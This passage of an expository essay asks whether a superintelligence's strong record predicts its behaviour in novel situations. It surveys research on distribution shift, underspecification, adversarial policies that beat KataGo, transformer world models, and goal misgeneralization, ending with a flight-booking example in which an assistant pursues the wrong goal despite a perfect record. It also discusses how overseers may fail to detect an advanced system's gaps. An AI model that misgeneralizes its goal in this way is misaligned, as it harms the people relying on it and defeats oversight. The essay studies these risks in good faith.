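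$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

On the left is $\varepsilon_T(h)$, the share of the new user's email that the filter will get wrong. The right-hand side has three parts:

- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the filter's error rate on the old users' email. Ordinary testing measures this.
- $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)$ compares the two collections of email. Take any two filters in the family and note how often they disagree on the old email and how often on the new. This term is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair produces. If two filters agree on nearly all the old email but often disagree on the new, good results on the old email can't settle which of them to trust.
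- $\lambda$ is the lowest total error, adding up both domains, that any single filter in the family could achieve. It is large if the new user wants to read the newsletters that everyone else marked as spam, because then no filter can suit them all.

Suppose the filter gets 2% of the old email wrong, the largest change in disagreement is 10 percentage points, and the best single filter has a total error of 3%. The filter's error rate on the new user's email is then at most 15%.

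A track record helps developers estimate only the 2%. To estimate the 10 points, they need a sample of the new user's email, which can be unsorted. To measure the 3%, they also need the right answers for some of that email. Otherwise, they have to assume that a good common filter exists. Developers have neither a sample nor the right answers for a situation that nobody has met or imagined.

The correction for limited data makes matters worse. With $m$ unsorted emails from each domain, it adds

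$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong and $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the family can produce. If $V$ and $m$ are both a million, this term alone is more than 20, while an error rate can't exceed 1. So the formula is no use for calculating the error of a large neural network. It is more useful as a list of what people would need to know.

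Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learning algorithms that have no correct answers from the new domain. They considered three assumptions: that inputs in the training and new domains are similar, that a single classifier could do well in both, and that the correct answer for each input stays the same. They proved that if either of the first two is missing, no such algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining assumptions.

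A popular remedy for differences between training data and new inputs is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. For some pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, this helps a great deal with one task and does serious damage in the other.

Greater intelligence does not get around the theorems, because they cover every algorithm and the learner's problem is missing information. However, they are worst-case results, which show that some tasks defeat a given method but not that most do. A superintelligence would also bring a great deal of knowledge to a new situation and could often ask questions or run experiments, so it might well succeed where the theorems offer no guarantee. Its success would then depend on whether its background assumptions held there, and its record in old situations may not have tested them.

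### Equal scores, different behaviour

Some present AI systems, like the two superintelligences imagined earlier, have identical records but behave differently in an untried situation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Arbitrary details of training determine which of these models the developers end up with, because the test data can't distinguish between them.

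One such detail is the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a training program makes, such as the starting values of the model's adjustable numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the seed between copies. They also took BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection, and repeated its final stage of training 30 times with different random choices.

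They then tested all the models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on versions that a program had severely degraded, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
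| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the spread between their scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs didn't clearly predict its score on pixelated ones, so a developer who picked the copy with the best ordinary score would not reliably have gotten the best one for pixelated images.

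The BiT results are mixed evidence for premise 2. The more capable model did better on every test, and by a wide margin on most. Its copies also differed less on pixelated images, but they differed more on images with altered contrast, so the choice of seed still mattered despite the extra capability.

Stated confidence can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random choices in the last stage of training. Two of these models were almost equally well calibrated on four types of camera that had supplied training images, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type that had supplied none. A clinic using the fifth type couldn't have told from the standard test which model's confidence was more reliable there.

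### Is this only the problem of induction?

One might object that the mathematics above only restates the problem of induction, which is that past observations never logically guarantee anything about unobserved cases. The same is true of a bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years, and people rightly drive across it.

Even so, people have good reason to extrapolate from tests when they know a mechanism that will keep working in the new conditions, or when they have measured a regularity that covers those conditions. The question is whether anyone has such a mechanism or regularity for a superintelligence.

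D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemic forecasting in which a record alone is not enough. In a simple standard model, $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early data determine this rate but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

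Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 per day. If people are infectious for 2 days and $\beta$ is 0.6, each person infects 1.2 others at first, and about 1.5% of the population is infected at once at the peak. If they are infectious for 20 days and $\beta$ is 0.15, each person infects 3 others at first, and the peak is about 30%. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well. More precise counts from the same weeks would hardly help distinguish them, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would. Epidemiologists use outside information of this sort because they can't get the answer from the fitted curve alone.

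For engineered systems, the outside information may be a known mechanism, such as how the thermometer's wire responds to heat, or a proof like CompCert's. Neural networks rarely have anything comparable.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) compares ways of predicting whether a language model's answers will be correct after a change such as added typing errors, a different language or reworded instructions. Methods based on the parts of the model's internal calculations that help produce the answer were much more accurate under these changes than methods based on other signals, and one of these methods did best in 8 of 10 comparisons. This supports the idea that knowledge of a mechanism justifies extrapolation, but the tasks were narrow and researchers had chosen the changes in advance.

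### Does accuracy in one setting predict accuracy in another?

A measured regularity can stand in for a mechanism, and machine learning has a striking one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, including neural networks and much older methods. They tested each model both on data like its training data and on data that differed in some way, then plotted one accuracy against the other. (They first stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the pattern clearer.)

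In most cases the points fell close to a straight line. The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is 1 when every point lies on the line. It was 0.996 for ImageNet models tested on new photographs that other researchers collected by nearly the same procedure. It was 0.984 for models that classified satellite images, even though the new images came from later years and Miller and colleagues scored each model on its worst region of the world. The fit was looser for models that identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras in new locations. There, $R^2$ was 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models that weren't.

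Accuracy usually fell in the new conditions, but by a predictable amount, and models that were better before the change were generally better after it. This is probably the best statistical evidence for premise 2. If the pattern continued, a system with almost perfect results in familiar conditions would also do very well in mildly different ones.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. The task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%.

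Sometimes the relation is reversed. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, trained Camelyon17 models for different lengths of time. Among models with the same starting point, those that did better at the old hospitals often did worse at the new one. They also found reversals to some extent in four of five other datasets. They attribute this to clues, like the grass behind the dogs, that can help in one setting and mislead in another, so the more a model relies on such a clue, the better it does in the old setting and the worse in the new one.

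They also explain how earlier researchers could have missed the reversal. When they kept only the models with the same length of training and plotted all the starting points on one graph, it disappeared from their own results.

More recent work suggests that the choice of test data accounts for part of the regularity. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of similar examples on which the usual pattern breaks down, and found them. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that, for chest X-rays, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average results there looked good. Because the search was designed to find exceptions, finding some doesn't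 mean that the average pattern is false, but an exception covering up to 75% of patients isn't small.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the correlation to test sets that leave out the most harmful changes, those in which a misleading clue stops working. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that data errors combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to destroy the correlation.

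The regularity holds for some changes and not others, and a model's score in the old conditions doesn't show which kind of change is coming. Examples from the new conditions can help. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a straight line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other usually follows nearly the same line. Researchers can measure agreement without knowing the correct answers, so they can check whether the pattern holds and then estimate accuracy in the new conditions. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), which tests methods of this kind, agreement ranked models by accuracy very well on two changed datasets (rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979), even though the models' stated confidence had become badly calibrated. A hospital that already has new scans could use this method, but it can't be applied to a situation that has not yet produced any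 data.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare disasters. A model could fall exactly on Miller's line and make its few mistakes in the cases where they do most harm. Nor does accuracy ensure that a system will recognise unfamiliar cases and hand them to a person. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compares image classifiers that learned from partly mislabelled data. In one setting, several had very similar accuracy but differed widely in how well they could tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

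A model's confidence can also become misleading on unfamiliar data. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracks a model's perplexity during training, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct output. On familiar data, perplexity was closely related to performance, with a correlation of −0.94. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version of the model had some of the highest perplexity, because it was much too confident in the answers it got wrong.

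## Superhuman skill with gaps: Go programs and other learned systems

Most of the classifiers discussed so far made plenty of ordinary mistakes, so it isn't very surprising that some did badly in new conditions. A defender of premise 2 might expect such gaps to close once a system becomes far better than any human. The board game Go is a good test of this because programs have been much stronger than the best human players for years, every game has a clear result, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

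### How KataGo learns and plays

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it, and capturing a large group usually decides the game.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search uses these probabilities to choose promising lines of play, follows them several moves ahead, and applies the network again to the positions it reaches. More search steps per move (Go programmers call them "visits") make KataGo stronger, but it plays very well even without search.

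KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts its neural network so that its move probabilities come closer to the moves its search rated best, and its estimates of winning closer to the actual results. The improved network then makes the search stronger in later games, which provide better examples to learn from. By 2022, this training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days, or about 41 years, on a single graphics processor.

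Self-play training gave some reason to expect robustness. Idealised versions of it provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and a program that plays millions of games against a strong opponent should encounter most of the tricks that work.

### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

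The attacker first won through a technicality in the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker, using about 14% as much computing power as was used to train KataGo.

The new attacker starts by building a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo has many opportunities to save its ring but doesn't take them. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring at once.

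| KataGo's search steps per move | Games played | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a typical lost game. That estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, so someone watching it would get almost no useful warning.

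The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats human professionals. A single ranking by strength therefore can't predict the results of these games.

Without additional training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player this weak should win almost no games against either. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used the method against several more top programs.

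### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun using the simplest one in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of the attack.

KataGo then never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues kept training the attacker against the improved KataGo, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. A retrained attacker still won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps.

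They also found an unrelated weakness: KataGo would sometimes give away two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. An attacker that exploited this "gift" won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 search steps. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to its training data, but another version of the cyclic attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 steps.

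For a broader defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat the attackers from the first eight rounds. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo. It won 81% of games at 512 search steps, again by capturing a ring, but only 4% at 4,096. The ninth-round attacker still won 42% at 65,536 steps.

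Human players find these variations on the ring about equally easy to handle. In training, KataGo evidently learned to defend against particular versions of the attack rather than the attack in general.

The remaining defence was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which assesses a position by building up from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this could make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached about the level of the best humans (*Adversarial policies in Go* puts it just short of superhuman), but it lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker at 65,536 steps. At 512 steps it also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

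So convolution was probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which both players share weaknesses. If neither has learned to attack a ring, leaving one exposed will usually go unpunished, and training will reinforce the mistake.

Protecting a Go program against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and attackers generally win less often when the program searches more. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely.

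The KataGo training site announced a new, very strong large network in April 2026. The win rates above are for older networks and may not hold for this one. But its strength in normal games isn't evidence that the weakness is gone, because the older networks were also superhuman in normal games.

### Adversarial and ordinary novelty

One objection is that these positions aren't novel situations in the ordinary sense. A program used years of processor time to search for positions KataGo would misjudge, which doesn't happen in normal use. The 97.3% is a dedicated attacker's success rate, not KataGo's failure rate when people use it to play or to analyse their games.

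This is correct, and it limits what the Go results can support. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it before Wang and colleagues published their attack. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, which suggests that the positions that expose it are very rare in normal play. In the earlier bound on failure rates, the untested share $q$ may have been tiny, and a person who only wanted a strong practice partner had little to worry about.

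But premise 2 concerns novel situations in general, not just those that arise by chance. The attack shows that a system can be far better than any human at a task and still have a gap that an amateur can exploit. $q$ can also change. Once the attack was public, people began creating ring positions deliberately, so the record of normal games became a worse guide to the positions KataGo would face. People would have much stronger reasons to look for gaps in an AI system that controlled money or infrastructure.

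A system can also find its own gaps by accident, without any adversary. Suppose it compares a billion possible plans using a learned estimate of how good each one is, and the estimate is far too high for one plan in a million. About 1,000 of the plans will be badly overrated, and the system is likely to choose one of them because it picks the plan with the highest score.

How often gaps matter without an adversary is still a separate question, and studies of other learned systems provide some evidence on it.

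### Taxi directions and unexpected turns

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "south-west". The models never received a map. One learned from shortest routes, and another from random walks through the streets.

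On journeys that were not in its training data, the shortest-route model gave directions that a driver could follow 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. They always left a route to the destination. The table shows the share of journeys for which the model gave valid directions.

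| Chance of a detour at each turn | Model trained on shortest routes | Model trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 moves, so with a 1% chance per turn only about a third of journeys would include a detour at all. The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to ruin the directions. (In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa describes the test as closing 1% of the streets, with accuracy falling to 67%. The published test changed turns and left the streets open.)

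A wrong turn is an ordinary kind of novelty, yet the two models looked equally good before the detours. This is another example of underspecification, and the practical difference between the models was larger than it was between the image classifiers.

The random-walk model was bigger and had far more training data, which may explain some of its advantage. But the success rate of a third model, which was just as big and trained on slight variations of the shortest routes, fell to 52% with a 1% chance of detours. Variety in the training data therefore seems to have mattered more than size. Random walks include many strange and inefficient routes, so a detour was much less unusual for a model trained on them.

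Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model had not learned a coherent map. The map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same model and concluded instead that it did have an accurate map and used it. They could read the taxi's current location from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed that activity to match a different intersection, the model usually chose a correct move from the new location.

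The errors came from the model's tracking of the taxi's location. Its internal signals for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the true location became weak, another could take over. This was a particular problem when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was at least 20 from its destination. Such cases made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

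For premise 2, this means that even good knowledge of the world may not be enough for a system to handle a new situation. The streets were the same and the map was accurate, but the model lost track of its position under conditions it had rarely encountered. The shortest-route model had a more basic problem. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections from it with the same accuracy.

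### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Navigation involves a fixed set of streets, but a physical law should apply far beyond the cases used to learn it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits well has learned such a law. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems that were not in its training data, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

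They then gave the model some extra training to predict the gravitational force on a planet. In Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

This model's predictions were poor, although a model that had already captured this law should need few examples. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. For a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, the program found the correct law every time.

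This may not count as a failure in a novel situation, because calculating a force is a different task from predicting a position, and the model didn't need Newton's law for its original job. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and predicted them very well decades before Newton explained them. But a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its ellipse, and Kepler's rules alone can't predict its new path. No one could tell from a perfect record of predicting planets whether the model could predict that path.

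Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the problem to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as separate symbols, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were no more related than distant ones. The researchers used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. Their transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of force, as in Newton's theory.

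This is encouraging because it means transformers can learn the more general rule. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, so they could recognise the better design. Developers can't make the same check when a system works on a problem whose underlying law nobody knows.

### Chess on unfamiliar boards

Chess provides better evidence for premise 2. For *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer to imitate the moves of Stockfish, the strongest chess program. The training data contained more than 500 million positions. The researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The model did not search ahead, and nothing in the program forced its moves to be legal.

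All the model's moves were legal on ordinary test positions, and about 97% were legal on the types of position that Mészáros and colleagues had removed. It did nearly as well on starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. Even on bizarre boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal. A model that had only memorised common positions could hardly have done this.

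Playing well was harder. On the boards full of knights, the model chose Stockfish's preferred move only 2% of the time. It did slightly worse on puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces than on ordinary ones, solving 54.7% compared with 58.8%. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third out of six at standard chess but fifth at Chess960. At Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, it played against versions of a related program that supports the variant, and came last.

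Against human players on the public chess site Lichess, the model's rating was about the same for Chess960 (1571) as for standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffled pieces handicapped both sides, while Stockfish searches for the best move in either game. A system can therefore seem to keep its skill in new conditions because its opponents are struggling too.

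A high rate of legal moves can also sound better than it is. In Horde, about 96% of the model's moves were legal. If each move were an independent trial, its chance of making 40 legal moves in a row would be

$$0.96^{40} \approx 0.20.$$

At the 99.92% it achieved in standard chess, the chance would be about 97%. When an agent takes many steps, a small loss of accuracy in new conditions can make it fail most of the time.

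This model was only about average by Lichess standards, so it can't show how a superhuman player would adapt. But it shows that learned systems can apply rules well beyond their training examples, and that their strategy may not generalize as far.

### Superhuman and perfect play

A superhuman player only has to be better than people, who may be far from perfect. In most games nobody can measure how far such a player is from perfect play, but some small games have exact solutions. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used two of these games to check programs trained by the method of AlphaZero, the self-play program on which KataGo's design is based.

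One was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The program chose a perfect move 78.5% of the time, but it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 test games, usually within the first few moves. Its record overstated its skill because its opponent, a copy of itself, also made mistakes. It went on to win from 14% of the positions it should have lost against perfect play. These results give some support to the idea that self-play can reward mistakes that the opponent doesn't exploit.

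In the other game, Chomp, players take turns removing blocks from a rectangular grid, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. In sample games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, the program played every winning position perfectly. A program trained the same way for a 9-by-10 board chose a perfect move only 61% of the time. Square boards have a simple winning strategy based on symmetry, which doesn't work when the sides are unequal, so two tasks that look almost identical can differ greatly in difficulty.

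Kong and colleagues then added hints from an exact solver to the training. On a 10-by-11 board, the improved program played all 60 complete games without a mistake. But when they started it from random positions, it chose a perfect move in only 29 of 35. Many of those positions had probably never come up in its perfect games.

In this small-scale example, the program was precise and reliable from the usual starting point, and the rules never changed, yet the inference from precision and reliability to predictable behavior in novel situations still failed. However, the random sample was small, and these were modest programs in simple games. KataGo is still the best evidence that something similar happens at the superhuman level. Even in its analysis of normal openings, more computation sometimes changes the evaluation. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), which concerns Go on a smaller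 board, reports that most lines rated as draws kept that rating but the ratings of some variations changed a great deal.

### What a general system could do about its gaps

All these systems are narrow, which is the main reason to be cautious about extending the results to a superintelligence. A human beginner can learn to avoid the cyclic attack from a short explanation, but KataGo can't read one. It also doesn't learn as it plays, so after losing 100 games to the attack it will play the next one the same way.

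A superintelligence could presumably train attackers against copies of itself, as the researchers did, examine its own internal signals, as Beckmann and colleagues did, or notice that a task was unfamiliar and ask for help. It could also draw on knowledge from many other fields. It seems likely to have far fewer simple gaps than KataGo and to repair most of those it found.

Still, finding a gap requires some sign that one exists. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% while it was losing, and a general system that judged its own work with a similarly faulty estimate could be just as confident. Independent checks would help, such as a second system with a different design, though that system could have the same gap. The vision transformer shared KataGo's weakness despite its different design, perhaps because it had also learned by self-play.

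A fix could also be less complete than it seems. KataGo's developer knew exactly what was wrong and trained the program against it for more than a year, but new variations of the attack still worked. In Go, the final score at least reveals the mistake. If a superintelligence designed a new material or an economic policy, people might not discover for years that part of its reasoning was wrong.

Human overseers would have trouble finding the remaining gaps. Go players used KataGo for years without noticing the ring, until a learning program found it, although people understood the mistake immediately once they saw it. A superintelligence's remaining mistakes might lie in work that people can't follow even after someone points to the error. Its gaps could then become both rarer and harder to foresee.

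## Predicting a more capable agent's actions, results and goals

If a superintelligence has no gaps like KataGo's and is as skilled in novel situations as in familiar ones, premise 2 is true as a claim about skill. But the original argument also needs premise 3, which is that a system that performs well in a novel situation does what its overseers expect there. Chess gives a good reason to doubt this premise and the best reason to accept a limited version of it.

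### Unpredictable moves, predictable wins

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried a similar story, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody else could write it either. An author can't work out what a far more intelligent character would do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of superintelligence, developed this into an argument about machines. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), explains the argument using Deep Blue. According to *Chess and Informatics*, this IBM chess computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play at least as well as Deep Blue, by making the predicted move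 in each position. Deep Blue's programmers could not play nearly that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves, even though they had written the program.

The argument rules out predicting every move, but an observer may still predict many of them. If Deep Blue's opponent captures its queen and it can safely capture a queen in return, a club player will usually guess that it will. The argument also applies only to prediction without a machine's help. A reader points out in a comment under the article that someone could, in principle, carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Overseers with enough computing power could likewise run a copy of a superintelligence and watch it. That might let them forecast its behavior very well in any situation they could set up for the copy, but not in one that nobody had thought of.

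Quirks can make weaker programs easier to predict. According to a text from the Future of Life Institute, people could describe early chess programs by habits such as moving the queen a lot, but these descriptions stopped working as the programs improved. A master trying to guess a strong program's next move can now do no better than guess which move is best.

Yet Deep Blue's programmers did know that it would try to win, and they could be fairly confident that it would beat almost anyone. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses its title to mean this combination of low confidence in a more intelligent agent's exact actions and high confidence in their result. It compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show that the forecast of the result is not simply the sum of the forecasts of the moves.

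Suppose a good amateur watches Deep Blue play and, in each position, estimates the probability that it will make each legal move. She gives 90% in total to moves that look sound to her, and 10% to moves that look like blunders, in case Deep Blue has seen something she hasn't. RandomBlue picks each of its moves at random, using her probabilities.

On any single turn, the amateur has the same forecast for both programs. But RandomBlue's chance of getting through a game of 40 moves without an apparent blunder is only

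$$0.9^{40} \approx 0.015.$$

A good amateur should expect RandomBlue to lose to any decent player, because most moves that look like blunders to her really are blunders. If her probabilities are well calibrated, Deep Blue will also make about four moves in 40 that look like blunders to her, but she should still expect it to win.

This is because Deep Blue plays a move only when its search rates that move above all the others, including the one she thought best. When it plays a move she considered unlikely, she should conclude that the move is probably better than she realised and the opponent is in a worse position than she thought. When RandomBlue plays the same move, the lottery has probably picked a bad one, and the opponent's chances improve.

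Unlike RandomBlue's choices, Deep Blue's are correlated with facts about the position that the amateur hasn't worked out because she can't follow every line of play to its end. If she could, her forecast of the moves would be enough to derive a forecast of the result.

The best case for predictability is that an agent's result becomes more certain as its skill increases, even though its moves become harder to foresee. Overseers who care only about the result don't need to foresee the moves, just as passengers who only want to arrive safely don't need to predict each turn their self-driving car makes.

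### What a forecast of the result requires

Greater skill makes an agent's results easier to predict only if the observer is right about its goal. The forecast that Deep Blue will win depends on knowing that it is trying to win. If someone secretly reprogrammed it to lose as quickly as possible, its skill would make a loss about as certain as a win had been.

The observer also has to be able to describe the result. This is easy in chess, where the rules define checkmate exactly, and someone who has bet on Deep Blue doesn't mind if it sacrifices its queen on the way to winning. If overseers ask a superintelligence to reduce a hospital's waiting times, they can forecast that waiting times will fall, but not what else will change. The hospital might stop admitting certain patients, for example, and people would mind that very much.

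Observers can sometimes predict what an agent will do without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. Someone who found it could guess that the cables were there to carry power efficiently, even without knowing the machine's purpose. Observers might similarly expect a superintelligence to acquire energy or money, because these are useful for almost any goal. But this does little to reassure them, because they would expect the same from a system whose goal they would hate.

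A more capable agent's actions are generally hard to predict, but simple, closed domains are an exception. Many people can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better than they do or surprise them much. Chomp on a square board is similar for anyone who knows the symmetry strategy. Overseers could keep a system's actions predictable by confining it to such tasks, but these tasks don't require a superintelligence.

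For most other tasks, overseers need to know the system's goal, and they may have to infer it from the system's record. If a short description fits the results of everything an agent has done, it may describe the agent's goal, and the agent may produce similar results in future. For example, if a chess program has won a hundred games, it is sensible to guess that it is trying to win. The more other goals would have led to the same record, the less reliable such a guess is in a new situation.

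### Different goals with the same record

*Goal Misgeneralization*, by the DeepMind researchers Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), gives a small numerical example. An AI assistant learns to book flights for Alice by studying her past choices. For Alice, each unit of cost lowers a flight's score by 1, each stop lowers it by 5 and a night flight lowers it by 3. The assistant has learned the correct penalty for stops, but has wrongly learned that each unit of cost adds 1 and a night flight adds 2. The table shows how both sets of preferences score the three flights on one of Alice's lists.

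| Flight | Cost | Stops | Time | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | Night | −10 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | Night | −12 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | Day | −13 | 3 |

Alice chose flight A because it was the only nonstop flight, and the assistant would choose it too. The same thing happens on another list of flights. The assistant therefore has a perfect record, although it is wrong about two of her three preferences. On a new list where these errors affect its choice, it books the worst flight for her.

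This is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues define a system as misgeneralizing its goal in a new setting if it is still capable of achieving the intended goal there, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. "Capable" means that people could quickly get the system to do the intended task well, for example with a different prompt or a little extra training. Behaviour "fits" a goal if the system already does that task well. The definition doesn't require the system to have desires or to represent a goal internally.

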